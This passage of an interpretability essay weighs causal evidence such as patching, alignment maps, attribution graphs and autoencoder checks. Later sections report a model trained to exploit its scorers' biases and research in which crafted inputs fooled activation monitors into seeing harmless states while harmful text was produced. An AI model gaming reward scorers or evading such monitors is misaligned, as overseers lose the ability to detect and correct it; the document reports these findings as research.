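- the network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer;
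- the network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers patches whose values come from other inputs, the kind researchers normally use. It requires that no two inputs share activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

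The adding task shows how the proof works. Suppose an experimenter wants to show that a network that adds three numbers starts by adding the last two. When she patches that sum from a run on (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the network should answer 1 + 12 = 13.

1. Since every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. A powerful map can convert them into two new numbers, each of which labels the input by itself. Say that both numbers are 17 for (1, 2, 3) and 42 for (4, 5, 7).
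2. The experimenter says that the first number stands for the sum of the last two inputs. The definition allows this, because 42 can only mean (4, 5, 7), and 5 + 7 is 12.
3. She patches the first number, which gives the pair (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this pair, because the two labels of an input always agree.
4. She converts the pair back into activations. Since the pair is new, the map can send it to any activations not already in use, including some that make the network answer 13.

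The test succeeds whether or not the network adds 5 and 7 first, because whoever built the map worked out that the answer should be 13 and chose activations that produce it. Another map could send the same pair to activations that produce 12, and the test would then seem to show that the network adds the first two numbers first. Both results require only that the network can output 13 and 12.

A rotation is much less flexible. In a layer of 16 neurons, 120 adjustable numbers determine the rotation, so an experimenter can't choose a separate destination for each of a million patched states. Most researchers use rotations or similar linear maps because they assume that networks store information in directions. The theorem shows how much causal tests depend on this assumption.

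### Matching an algorithm to random weights

An existence proof doesn't show that training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. They used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network must determine whether two pairs of items both match or both fail to match. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99 per cent accurate. With linear maps, the IIA for the tree-shaped algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer encodes the results of the two comparisons by then. With a non-linear map, itself a small neural network, the IIA was almost perfect at every layer.

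They then tested networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most powerful map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The non-linear map did not succeed with every algorithm. No map scored above about 50 per cent on one that stored only the first item and worked out everything else at the end. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data to 1,000 patches, the non-linear map got over 99 per cent of those right, but on the full set of 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55 per cent, even on the examples used for training. A suitable map exists, according to the theorem, but theirs was too small to represent it. In practice, then, a limited map is not quite guaranteed a high score.

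The results for language models are more worrying. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and a version of the task about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded which of the two names was repeated as the giver. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to models of all four sizes with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but the most powerful map already matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly before then.

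Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and during training their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This is a good reason to trust them more. But their scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the map on names that were not in its training data. When the model had random weights, the match failed on these names, even with powerful maps. When the model was fully trained, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. In their discussion, they write as if the map failed on new names in general, but their detailed results show the failure only for random weights. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the original score could not do.

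Testing on new names can expose a map that has memorised its examples. But if the activations contain enough information to work out which name came back, a powerful map could learn a general rule for doing so with any names, whether or not the model uses such a rule. The same problem arose for probes, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be.

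### When a patch switches on an unused path

Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose that x is 0 or 1 and that

n1 = x
n2 = 0
n3 = x
y = 2n2 + n3.

The output does not depend on n1, and n2 is 0 for every input, so x affects y only through n3. An experimenter who studies only n1 and n2 rewrites them as their sum, u = n1 + n2, and their difference, v = n1 − n2. Both u and v are 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1.

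She runs the network with x = 0 and patches in the value of u from x = 1. This makes u 1 and leaves v at 0, so n1 and n2 are both 0.5, and y rises from 0 to 1. If she patches in the other direction, n2 becomes −0.5 and y falls from 1 to 0. The chain x → u → y predicts both results, so its IIA is 100 per cent. But u plays no part in how x normally affects y. The patch worked by moving n2 away from 0, which no input does. If she had copied both neurons from the other run, n2 would have stayed at 0 and y would not have changed.

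Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned of this kind of case in 2023, saying that patching a subspace (a combination of neurons such as u) can activate a dormant path and create an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued that an explanation found by distributed alignment search still lets researchers predict and control the model. Sutter and colleagues report two more arguments from the reply: that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causation. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues made the point about definitions again in 2025. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the method, is an author of both the reply and the published version of the criticism.

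Méloux and colleagues think the two sides can settle the dispute by stating what they want from an explanation. That works for the example. The chain serves an experimenter who wants to control y, since u gives her that control and the chain correctly predicts what her patches will do. But it is the wrong explanation if she wants to know how the network gets from x to y. It also fails Craver and colleagues' matching condition, because the patch pushes n2 outside its normal range.

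The theorem about unrestricted maps, which came after this exchange, makes the criticism harder to dismiss. In step 4 of the adding example, the map also puts the network into states that no input produces and relies on how the network behaves in them. A linear map can do this by accident, but an unrestricted map can be chosen to do it for every patch.

### Three ways to replace a value

Researchers who patch or ablate whole components don't need an alignment map, but they still have to choose a replacement value. Suppose a model's preference for "are" over "is" is a score, a + b + c, and the text is formal and begins "The keys". Component a is 5 on every text. Component b is 2 after a plural noun and −2 after a singular one. Component c is 3 in formal writing and −3 in informal writing. The score is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, and so are formal and informal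 writing, b and c each average 0.

The table shows how much the score falls when an experimenter replaces one component:

| Component | with zero | with its average | with its value on "The key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Each method ranks a different component first. Setting a component to zero shows how much the score relies on its output, so the constant a comes first. Replacing the output with its average removes only what is unusual about this text, so a drops out and c comes first. Patching from "The key" leaves only b. If a researcher kept every component whose removal lowers the score by at least 1, her circuit would contain three components with zeroing, two with averaging and one with patching.

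None of these results is mistaken, but the claim that "b is the circuit for grammatical agreement" leaves out the choice that produced it. The 85 perfect circuits for XOR also depend on such a choice. Méloux and colleagues completely removed everything outside each circuit. If they had replaced those parts with average values, other circuits might have passed.

### Saying what the evidence leaves open

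Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers state three things along with any causal claim:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity they want to know;
- the intervention class, which is the set of changes that define this quantity;
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

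Joshi's co-authors include Aaron Mueller, who recommends the chain definition. In the example above, the estimand could be the change in the score when b takes its singular value instead of its plural one. The intervention class would consist of swaps between matched texts. The equivalence class would include every model of the score that predicts the same change, such as a + b + c and a + b³/4 + c, because b³/4 equals b when b is 2 or −2. Setting b to 0 would not distinguish these two models either, but setting it to 1 would, because b³/4 would then be 0.25 instead of 1.

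Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is the same for every explanation in the class and differs between classes. The effect of swapping b is 4 in both models, so the researcher can report it with confidence even though she doesn't know the function.

What someone can identify in a system therefore depends on what they can do to it. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but anyone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, she can't find a separate representation of each until she has texts in which one changes without the other.

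They also use Pearl's ladder of evidence, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. If editing a layer makes a model refuse more requests, the experiment supports the claim that the edit increases refusals under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer is the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

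If an intervention is a specific edit to the activations, an experimenter can find out what the model would have done by running the same prompt again with the edit. Joshi and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that claims about unobserved interventions on the same prompt are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Claims about concepts are harder to test, such as what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful. The experimenter has to know which edit corresponds to "harmful", and the evidence may not settle that.

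A researcher can rarely list an entire equivalence class. The attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, and those are only the candidate circuits. But she can name the rival explanations she considered and say which ones her experiments excluded. Most claims about circuits don't include even this, although the full definition requires much more.

### When two interpretations are the same

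If several explanations pass the same tests, some of them may differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout an algorithm would produce an equivalent interpretation. Two algorithms that both fit one XOR network are not equivalent if some other network fits only one of them.

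Nobody can check every possible model, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they repeatedly check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, the answer should be yes about half the time, and the score, which they call congruity, is close to 1. The score is 0 if a model's activations are always closer to those of its own variant.

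They first tested this on models they had built themselves, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each model had to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and they made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how different the algorithms were.

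Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for the task about Mary and John, and that Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this finding, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same interpretation.

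The method has some of the problems it is meant to avoid. To make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lie outside the circuit, and more than one circuit may fit. They also measure similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one model's activations into the other's, so they rely on an assumption like the one behind linear alignment maps. A high score also doesn't show which of several candidate algorithms the two models share.

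### Living with several explanations

Some scientists accept rival theories that make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment. A researcher who only wants to predict or steer a model could likewise use whichever explanation is most convenient.

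This is reasonable as long as the explanations have the same implications for what she plans to do. If she wants to remove a behaviour, for example, she needs to know about any backup circuit. She can also look for what the candidates have in common. If every perfect circuit in a complete search contains a certain neuron, the network can't perform perfectly without it, because otherwise the rest of the network would be a perfect circuit that lacks that neuron.

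Restricting the alignment maps blocks the construction in the theorem and is probably the best default. But some networks may store information in a way that no linear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of this in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single explanation. The map that produced the illusion with n2 was linear, and the 159 placements for XOR used no rotation.

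Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor circuit size singled out one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest also requiring researchers to show that the parts they leave out make no difference. To catch a backup circuit, researchers would have to test those parts with the proposed circuit removed, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

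Researchers should test on new inputs whenever they train a map, because the test takes little effort and exposed the match with random weights. But it would not have exposed the illusion with n2, which works for every value of x. It also doesn't help much with XOR, which has only four inputs apart from the noise. To narrow down those candidates, an experimenter would have to try new interventions, such as changing the neurons that an explanation leaves out and checking whether the answer stays the same.

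## Should interpretability require a complete causal path?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a researcher claims that the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. Before accepting this as a mechanism, a reader could ask her for

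- some causal evidence, such as an intervention inside the model that changes the answer;
- a causal role for each part she names, so that whatever stands for Texas must depend on "Dallas" and affect "Austin";
- an unbroken path from the words of the prompt to the answer, with no step missing.

Each of these demands is harder to meet than the last. A researcher could learn by ablation that a layer matters without knowing what it does. She could also show what the Texas part does without knowing how its influence reaches the output. Mueller and colleagues recommend defining a mechanism as a chain from cause to effect, which suggests the strictest demand, an unbroken path. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that this strict usage had not caught on widely, but two other writers have since made it part of their definition of the field.

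### A chain without gaps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. A valid explanation must be

- model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the model's probabilities;
- ontic, so it refers to real things inside the model and not to convenient fictions;
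- falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could fail;
- causal-mechanistic, so it goes from cause to effect in a continuous chain "without any unexplained gaps".

The last condition excludes explanations by correlation, by purpose and by general law. Saying that temperature predicts ice cream sales, or that the heart is for pumping blood, leaves out the steps in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Salmon's 1984 book for the end-to-end requirement, and Mueller and colleagues cite it for their definition. The citation is fair to the extent that Salmon wanted continuous processes between causes and effects.

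Their main argument starts from generalisation. A network can answer questions it has never seen only if it has picked up regularities from its training data, and these leave structure inside it that an explanation can get right or wrong. They call the ideal account of this structure the "ur-explanation", and say an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the network's answers is not enough, because different algorithms can give the same answers.

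They also want to keep researchers from accepting an explanation just because it is plausible. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), points out that two teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations looked valid.

These are good reasons to ask for a causal role for each part, but weaker reasons to ask for a path without gaps. Suppose a researcher correctly identifies three of the five steps in a process, tests each one, and marks the other two as unknown. Her explanation is incomplete but not false, and it is more than a plausible story because it can be tested.

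Faithfulness is also defined as a matter of degree, whereas the condition on valid explanations is all-or-nothing. Read literally, a requirement to match the network at every layer would even count against the tree for hierarchical equality. The tree predicted the result of every patch, but it has no variable for the network's second hidden layer.

Whether a causal chain has gaps depends on how closely someone looks. A transformer performs millions of additions and multiplications between any two layers, and every useful explanation skips nearly all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this later in the same paper. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. They think the right choice depends on whether someone wants to make crude interventions, guarantee how a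 model will perform, or satisfy scientific curiosity. If so, whether a chain has gaps also depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a good test of how much the strict demand would exclude. They are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model with such heads predicts "Sally". It takes two heads in different layers:

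1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer brings in the information that the previous word was "Aunt".
2. At the final "Aunt", the induction head looks for a position that carries this information, finds "Sally", and raises the score of that word.

A researcher can test both parts. If she removes the earlier head's information from the position of "Sally", the induction head should stop attending there. If she ablates the induction head, the score for "Sally" should fall.

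This is close to a complete path in a two-layer model with no MLPs, but not in a large model, where many later layers may strengthen or weaken what the induction head wrote and other parts of the model may also support the name. Someone who insisted on an unbroken path would have to accept the explanation for the small model and reject it for the large one, even if the two heads did the same thing in both.

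The strict demand for a complete causal path also fits poorly with the usual claim about induction heads, that they continue many kinds of patterns in many texts. This claim doesn't describe a path from a particular input to a particular output. The same kind of part can belong to many paths. In the circuit for "Mary", for example, induction heads help the model avoid a name instead of repeating it. A researcher may understand such a part well even before tracing any path to the end.

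### How far attribution graphs get

Researchers at Anthropic have come close enough to a full path on single prompts to show what the strict demand would involve. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that produces an "attribution graph", a map of the steps by which a model arrives at one token on one prompt. The difficulty is that MLPs are non-linear and their neurons respond to unrelated things. So they train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream:

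a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and the W's and D's are learned. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones.

The substitute model is imperfect, so for each prompt researchers add an error term wherever it differs from the original. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head keeps the attention weights it gave to other positions in the original run. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes the product of the first feature's activation and a weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin"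 feature, a "say a capital" feature contributes 3, and an error term contributes 1. The "say Austin" feature receives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Five sixths of this comes from features that a researcher can trace further back, and the rest comes from an error term, which has no inputs in the graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" for the prompt about Dallas, and tested it in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results show that each part had a causal role, and they would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin".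 But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues report similar parallel routes for almost every prompt they studied.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured the remainder in several ways. Their largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and the error for a smaller, 18-layer model was about 11.5 per cent. When they ran the smaller model's substitute without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure is for fairly hard cases.

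The replacement score comes closest to measuring an unbroken path. It is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through features all the way back to the words of the prompt. In one example graph it was 0.61, so about two fifths of the influence began at error terms. A more lenient score, which gives credit for each step whose inputs are mostly known, was 0.80 for the same graph. With an older type of transcoder, which writes to only one layer, the lenient score was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. So the inputs to individual steps can be mostly known even when most of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt.

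A path in the graph may also differ from the path in the model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the older transcoder showed seven consecutive steps of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer, the graph doesn't show it. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well their adjusted model predicts the effects of changes to the original. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, which is a serious problem for a method meant to follow influence through many layers.

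Freezing the attention patterns leaves a different kind of gap. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt about Aunt Sally in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had direct connections from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". This path runs from input to output, but it is nearly useless because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". Suppose the induction head adds wv to the score for "Sally", where w is its attention to the earlier "Sally" and v is what it copies from there. With w = 0.9 and v = 10, it adds 9. If the text had said "Uncle Sally" the first time, w might have been 0.1, and the head would have added only 1. A graph that freezes w at 0.9 still gives 9. The graph has no arrows showing how w depends on the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is what explains the attention pattern.

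Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended showed that the model answered "B" because of features that were active after "(B)", but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a garbled request to write malware. Nearly everything the graph showed on the garbled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features unless a researcher adds them by hand. This matters because Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are active by default, and it answers a question about a famous person partly because other features have suppressed them.

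Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that this is difficult to quantify, that they chose to report successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic (2025) released the tools for open-weight models two months later, so other researchers can check the estimate on their own prompts. If mechanistic interpretability required explanations without gaps, even the successful quarter would not qualify. That seems wrong for the Dallas and Oakland experiment, from which we learned something definite about how the model answers.

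### What goes wrong without causal evidence

The case for the weakest demand, that there be some causal evidence, is much stronger. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The first is that the activations carry information about the property, which is all a probe tests. The model must also use that information, and patching must be able to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

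Sparse autoencoders raise the same doubt on a larger scale, because people often judge them by how easy their features are to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. For each sampled feature, another language model described the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

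Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the features of trained networks are meaningless. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. In random networks, they mostly kept responding to one or a few words. A random network still passes on information about which word it has read, and an autoencoder may describe that information correctly. The scores did not measure whether the features had become more abstract.

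Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that one popular causal test does not solve the problem. They kept the network trained but made parts of the autoencoder random. In some versions they fixed the features' directions, or the patterns that activate the features, at random values. In another they let the directions move only a little from a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when the researchers used single features as probes. On the causal test, which measures how well someone can use the features to make precise edits to what a model says, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

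Passing the editing test is some causal evidence, because the test involves interventions. It shows that someone can use these features to change the output, but not that the network itself computes with them, as a causal role for each part would require. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, mainly the most frequent ones, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A researcher who relied on the reconstruction alone would not have noticed that the rest were missing.

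### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Causal evidence about one intervention may not carry over to another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right, such as that Paris is in France. Earlier researchers had located facts by causal tracing. They added random noise to the word "Paris", which stopped the model from answering correctly, then restored the original activations in one small group of layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. They used the average results to decide which layer to edit to change the model's answer.

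Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better in the layers where tracing had located each fact. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

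The first figure is hard to interpret because the average edit was more than 96 per cent successful at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. Still, if an edit works almost anywhere, knowing where the fact is doesn't help much in choosing where to edit. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target. On that task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

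This result is a better argument for being specific about the causal claim than for rejecting causal methods, though people sometimes use it to reject them. Restoring an activation in a damaged run shows that the activation carries enough information to bring back the answer. Editing changes the parameters, and may work by overriding the fact further along instead of changing it where it is stored. By 2026, Mueller and colleagues treated "localization and editing" as a separate goal, judged mainly by how well the edited model performs, and did not require researchers pursuing it to understand the components they edit.

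### Explanations that are not paths

Causal evidence need not come from an experiment on the network. Someone who knows the equations can work out what an intervention would do, and the weights of a network supply the equations. Researchers have explained small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, largely by reading the weights. A simple version has twelve numbers, each of which the network turns into an angle of 30 degrees times the number. It can then combine the angles for a and b with the identity

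cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

together with the matching one for the sine, and give each possible answer c the score

cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

For 8 + 6, the angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, the answer 3 gets about 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1. This derivation also predicts the effects of interventions, such as what the network would answer if someone rotated the angle for a by 30 degrees. A rule that every study must include an intervention would therefore be too strict, although an experiment is a good way to catch a mistake in the reading.

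Reading weights is much harder in large models. Ameisen and colleagues could read the weights for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Elsewhere they mostly found the weights between features difficult to understand, partly because many weights connect features in ways that don't matter on real text.

The clock also shows what a geometric explanation adds. Neighboring numbers lie at similar angles, so they get similar scores, and noise inside the network should cause it to miss by one more often than by six. We can explain this by the shape in which the network arranges the numbers, without following any single calculation from beginning to end. In related work mentioned by Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found small groups of directions in language models that track a number's size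 and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only the information in those directions, the models could still do much of the addition task.

Other explanations concern how a network came to be as it is. Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn a general rule. Varma and colleagues (2023) attributed this to training gradually favouring the more efficient of the competing circuits, the one that gets the same result with smaller parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this explanation as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothetical measure of efficiency, so it doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability under their definition.

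Lindsey and colleagues needed training history to make sense of one of their graphs. They studied a model trained to exploit the known biases of the systems that score its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". They expected features that represent these biases to drive the answer. Those features contributed, but features for herbs and other ordinary recipe topics had a stronger influence. The graph showed this influence but didn't explain why features for herbs would lead to chocolate. Training had apparently built the preference into the model's handling of recipes in general.

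None of these explanations competes with a causal path through the network, because they answer different questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that work outside their definition can be useful. Whether to call it "mechanistic" is partly the dispute about names that Saphra and Wiegreffe described. But a researcher who accepted only end-to-end paths would reject some of the best available explanations of why those paths have the form they do.

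Finding a causal path also usually depends on less rigorous work. Mueller and colleagues grant that sparse autoencoders help people who don't yet have a hypothesis. The transcoders behind attribution graphs help in the same way, and their training also involves no interventions. Lindsey and colleagues expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. Researchers who accepted only finished causal explanations would still need correlational tools to find them.

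### Control without a known path

In the soup example, the route through the bias features was weak, but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model answered "vegetables" instead of "chocolate". Someone who only wanted to change the answer could have stopped there. Changing an output may still require some knowledge of the model's internals. The same model family writes rhyming couplets partly by choosing a rhyme in advance. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the planned word "rabbit" and added "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break before the second line. They needed to know where to intervene, but not every step from there to the rhyme.

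Some critics go further and doubt that causal explanations of a network's parts are much use for safety, citing two groups of experiments. Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested monitors that look for signs of harmful output in a model's activations, including probes and sparse autoencoders. They found inputs that made the activations look harmless while the model still produced harmful text more than 90 per cent of the time. When the defenders retrained a monitor on these attacks, new attacks defeated it, for more than 70 rounds. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed a layer from Chinchilla 7B, other layers typically made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, even though the model had been trained without dropout. The critics conclude that a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal states and routes, so knowing one gives little control over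 the behaviour.

The experiments with monitors support a narrower conclusion. The monitors detected patterns that normally correlate with harmful output, and the attackers broke that correlation. A harmful answer must still have had causes inside the model, and a good trace of that run could in principle have found them. But a trace of the next attack might have found different causes, so the critics are right that an accurate path for one prompt may not generalise. Self-repair poses a similar problem, because a path that is accurate for an undisturbed run leaves out backups like those in the circuit for "Mary".

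In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a "pragmatic" interpretability that puts measurable tasks ahead of reverse-engineering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on later tasks as a virtue that can make one explanation better than another, but they treat a causal chain as essential, so usefulness can't make up for the lack of one.

Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. If the task is to stop a model from recommending chocolate, an intervention that works without bad side effects succeeds even if nobody knows why. But that success is only weak evidence that the researchers understood the model, since Korznikov's partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on an editing test. The pragmatic approach also depends on the task resembling the situation people care about. A team can measure whether a model stops mentioning chocolate, but it may have no measurable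 task for a behaviour it has not thought of.

### What to ask for

Mueller and colleagues separate three aims (explaining a behaviour, verifying a hypothesis, and locating or editing something) and give each its own criteria. The causal evidence required should also depend on the aim.

It seems right to ask researchers to show that each part they name in an explanation has a causal role, and to say honestly what is missing. The explanation of "Austin" meets this standard. It includes a few named parts, predictions of what happens when someone changes them, and an acknowledgment that there is also a shortcut and an unexplained remainder. An unbroken path would be better, but requiring one would mean treating a partial explanation that has passed its tests the same as a guess.

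A researcher testing a hypothesis should gather whatever evidence distinguishes it from its rivals. A single well-chosen patch can refute the claim that a network adds the first two numbers first, even if no one has traced the rest of the path. Showing that the route through "Texas" is the only one takes much more evidence, because the researcher has to show that nothing else in the network leads to the answer.

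An engineer who wants to change a behaviour can start with an intervention and test it on many inputs, including ones meant to defeat it. Knowing the path may help her choose an intervention or predict where it will fail, but a successful test is more relevant. If she has to guarantee that a dangerous behaviour can't occur, even a complete path on one prompt is not enough, because she also has to know about the other routes, the backups and the features that happened to be inactive on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a good chance that the method would have missed the problem.
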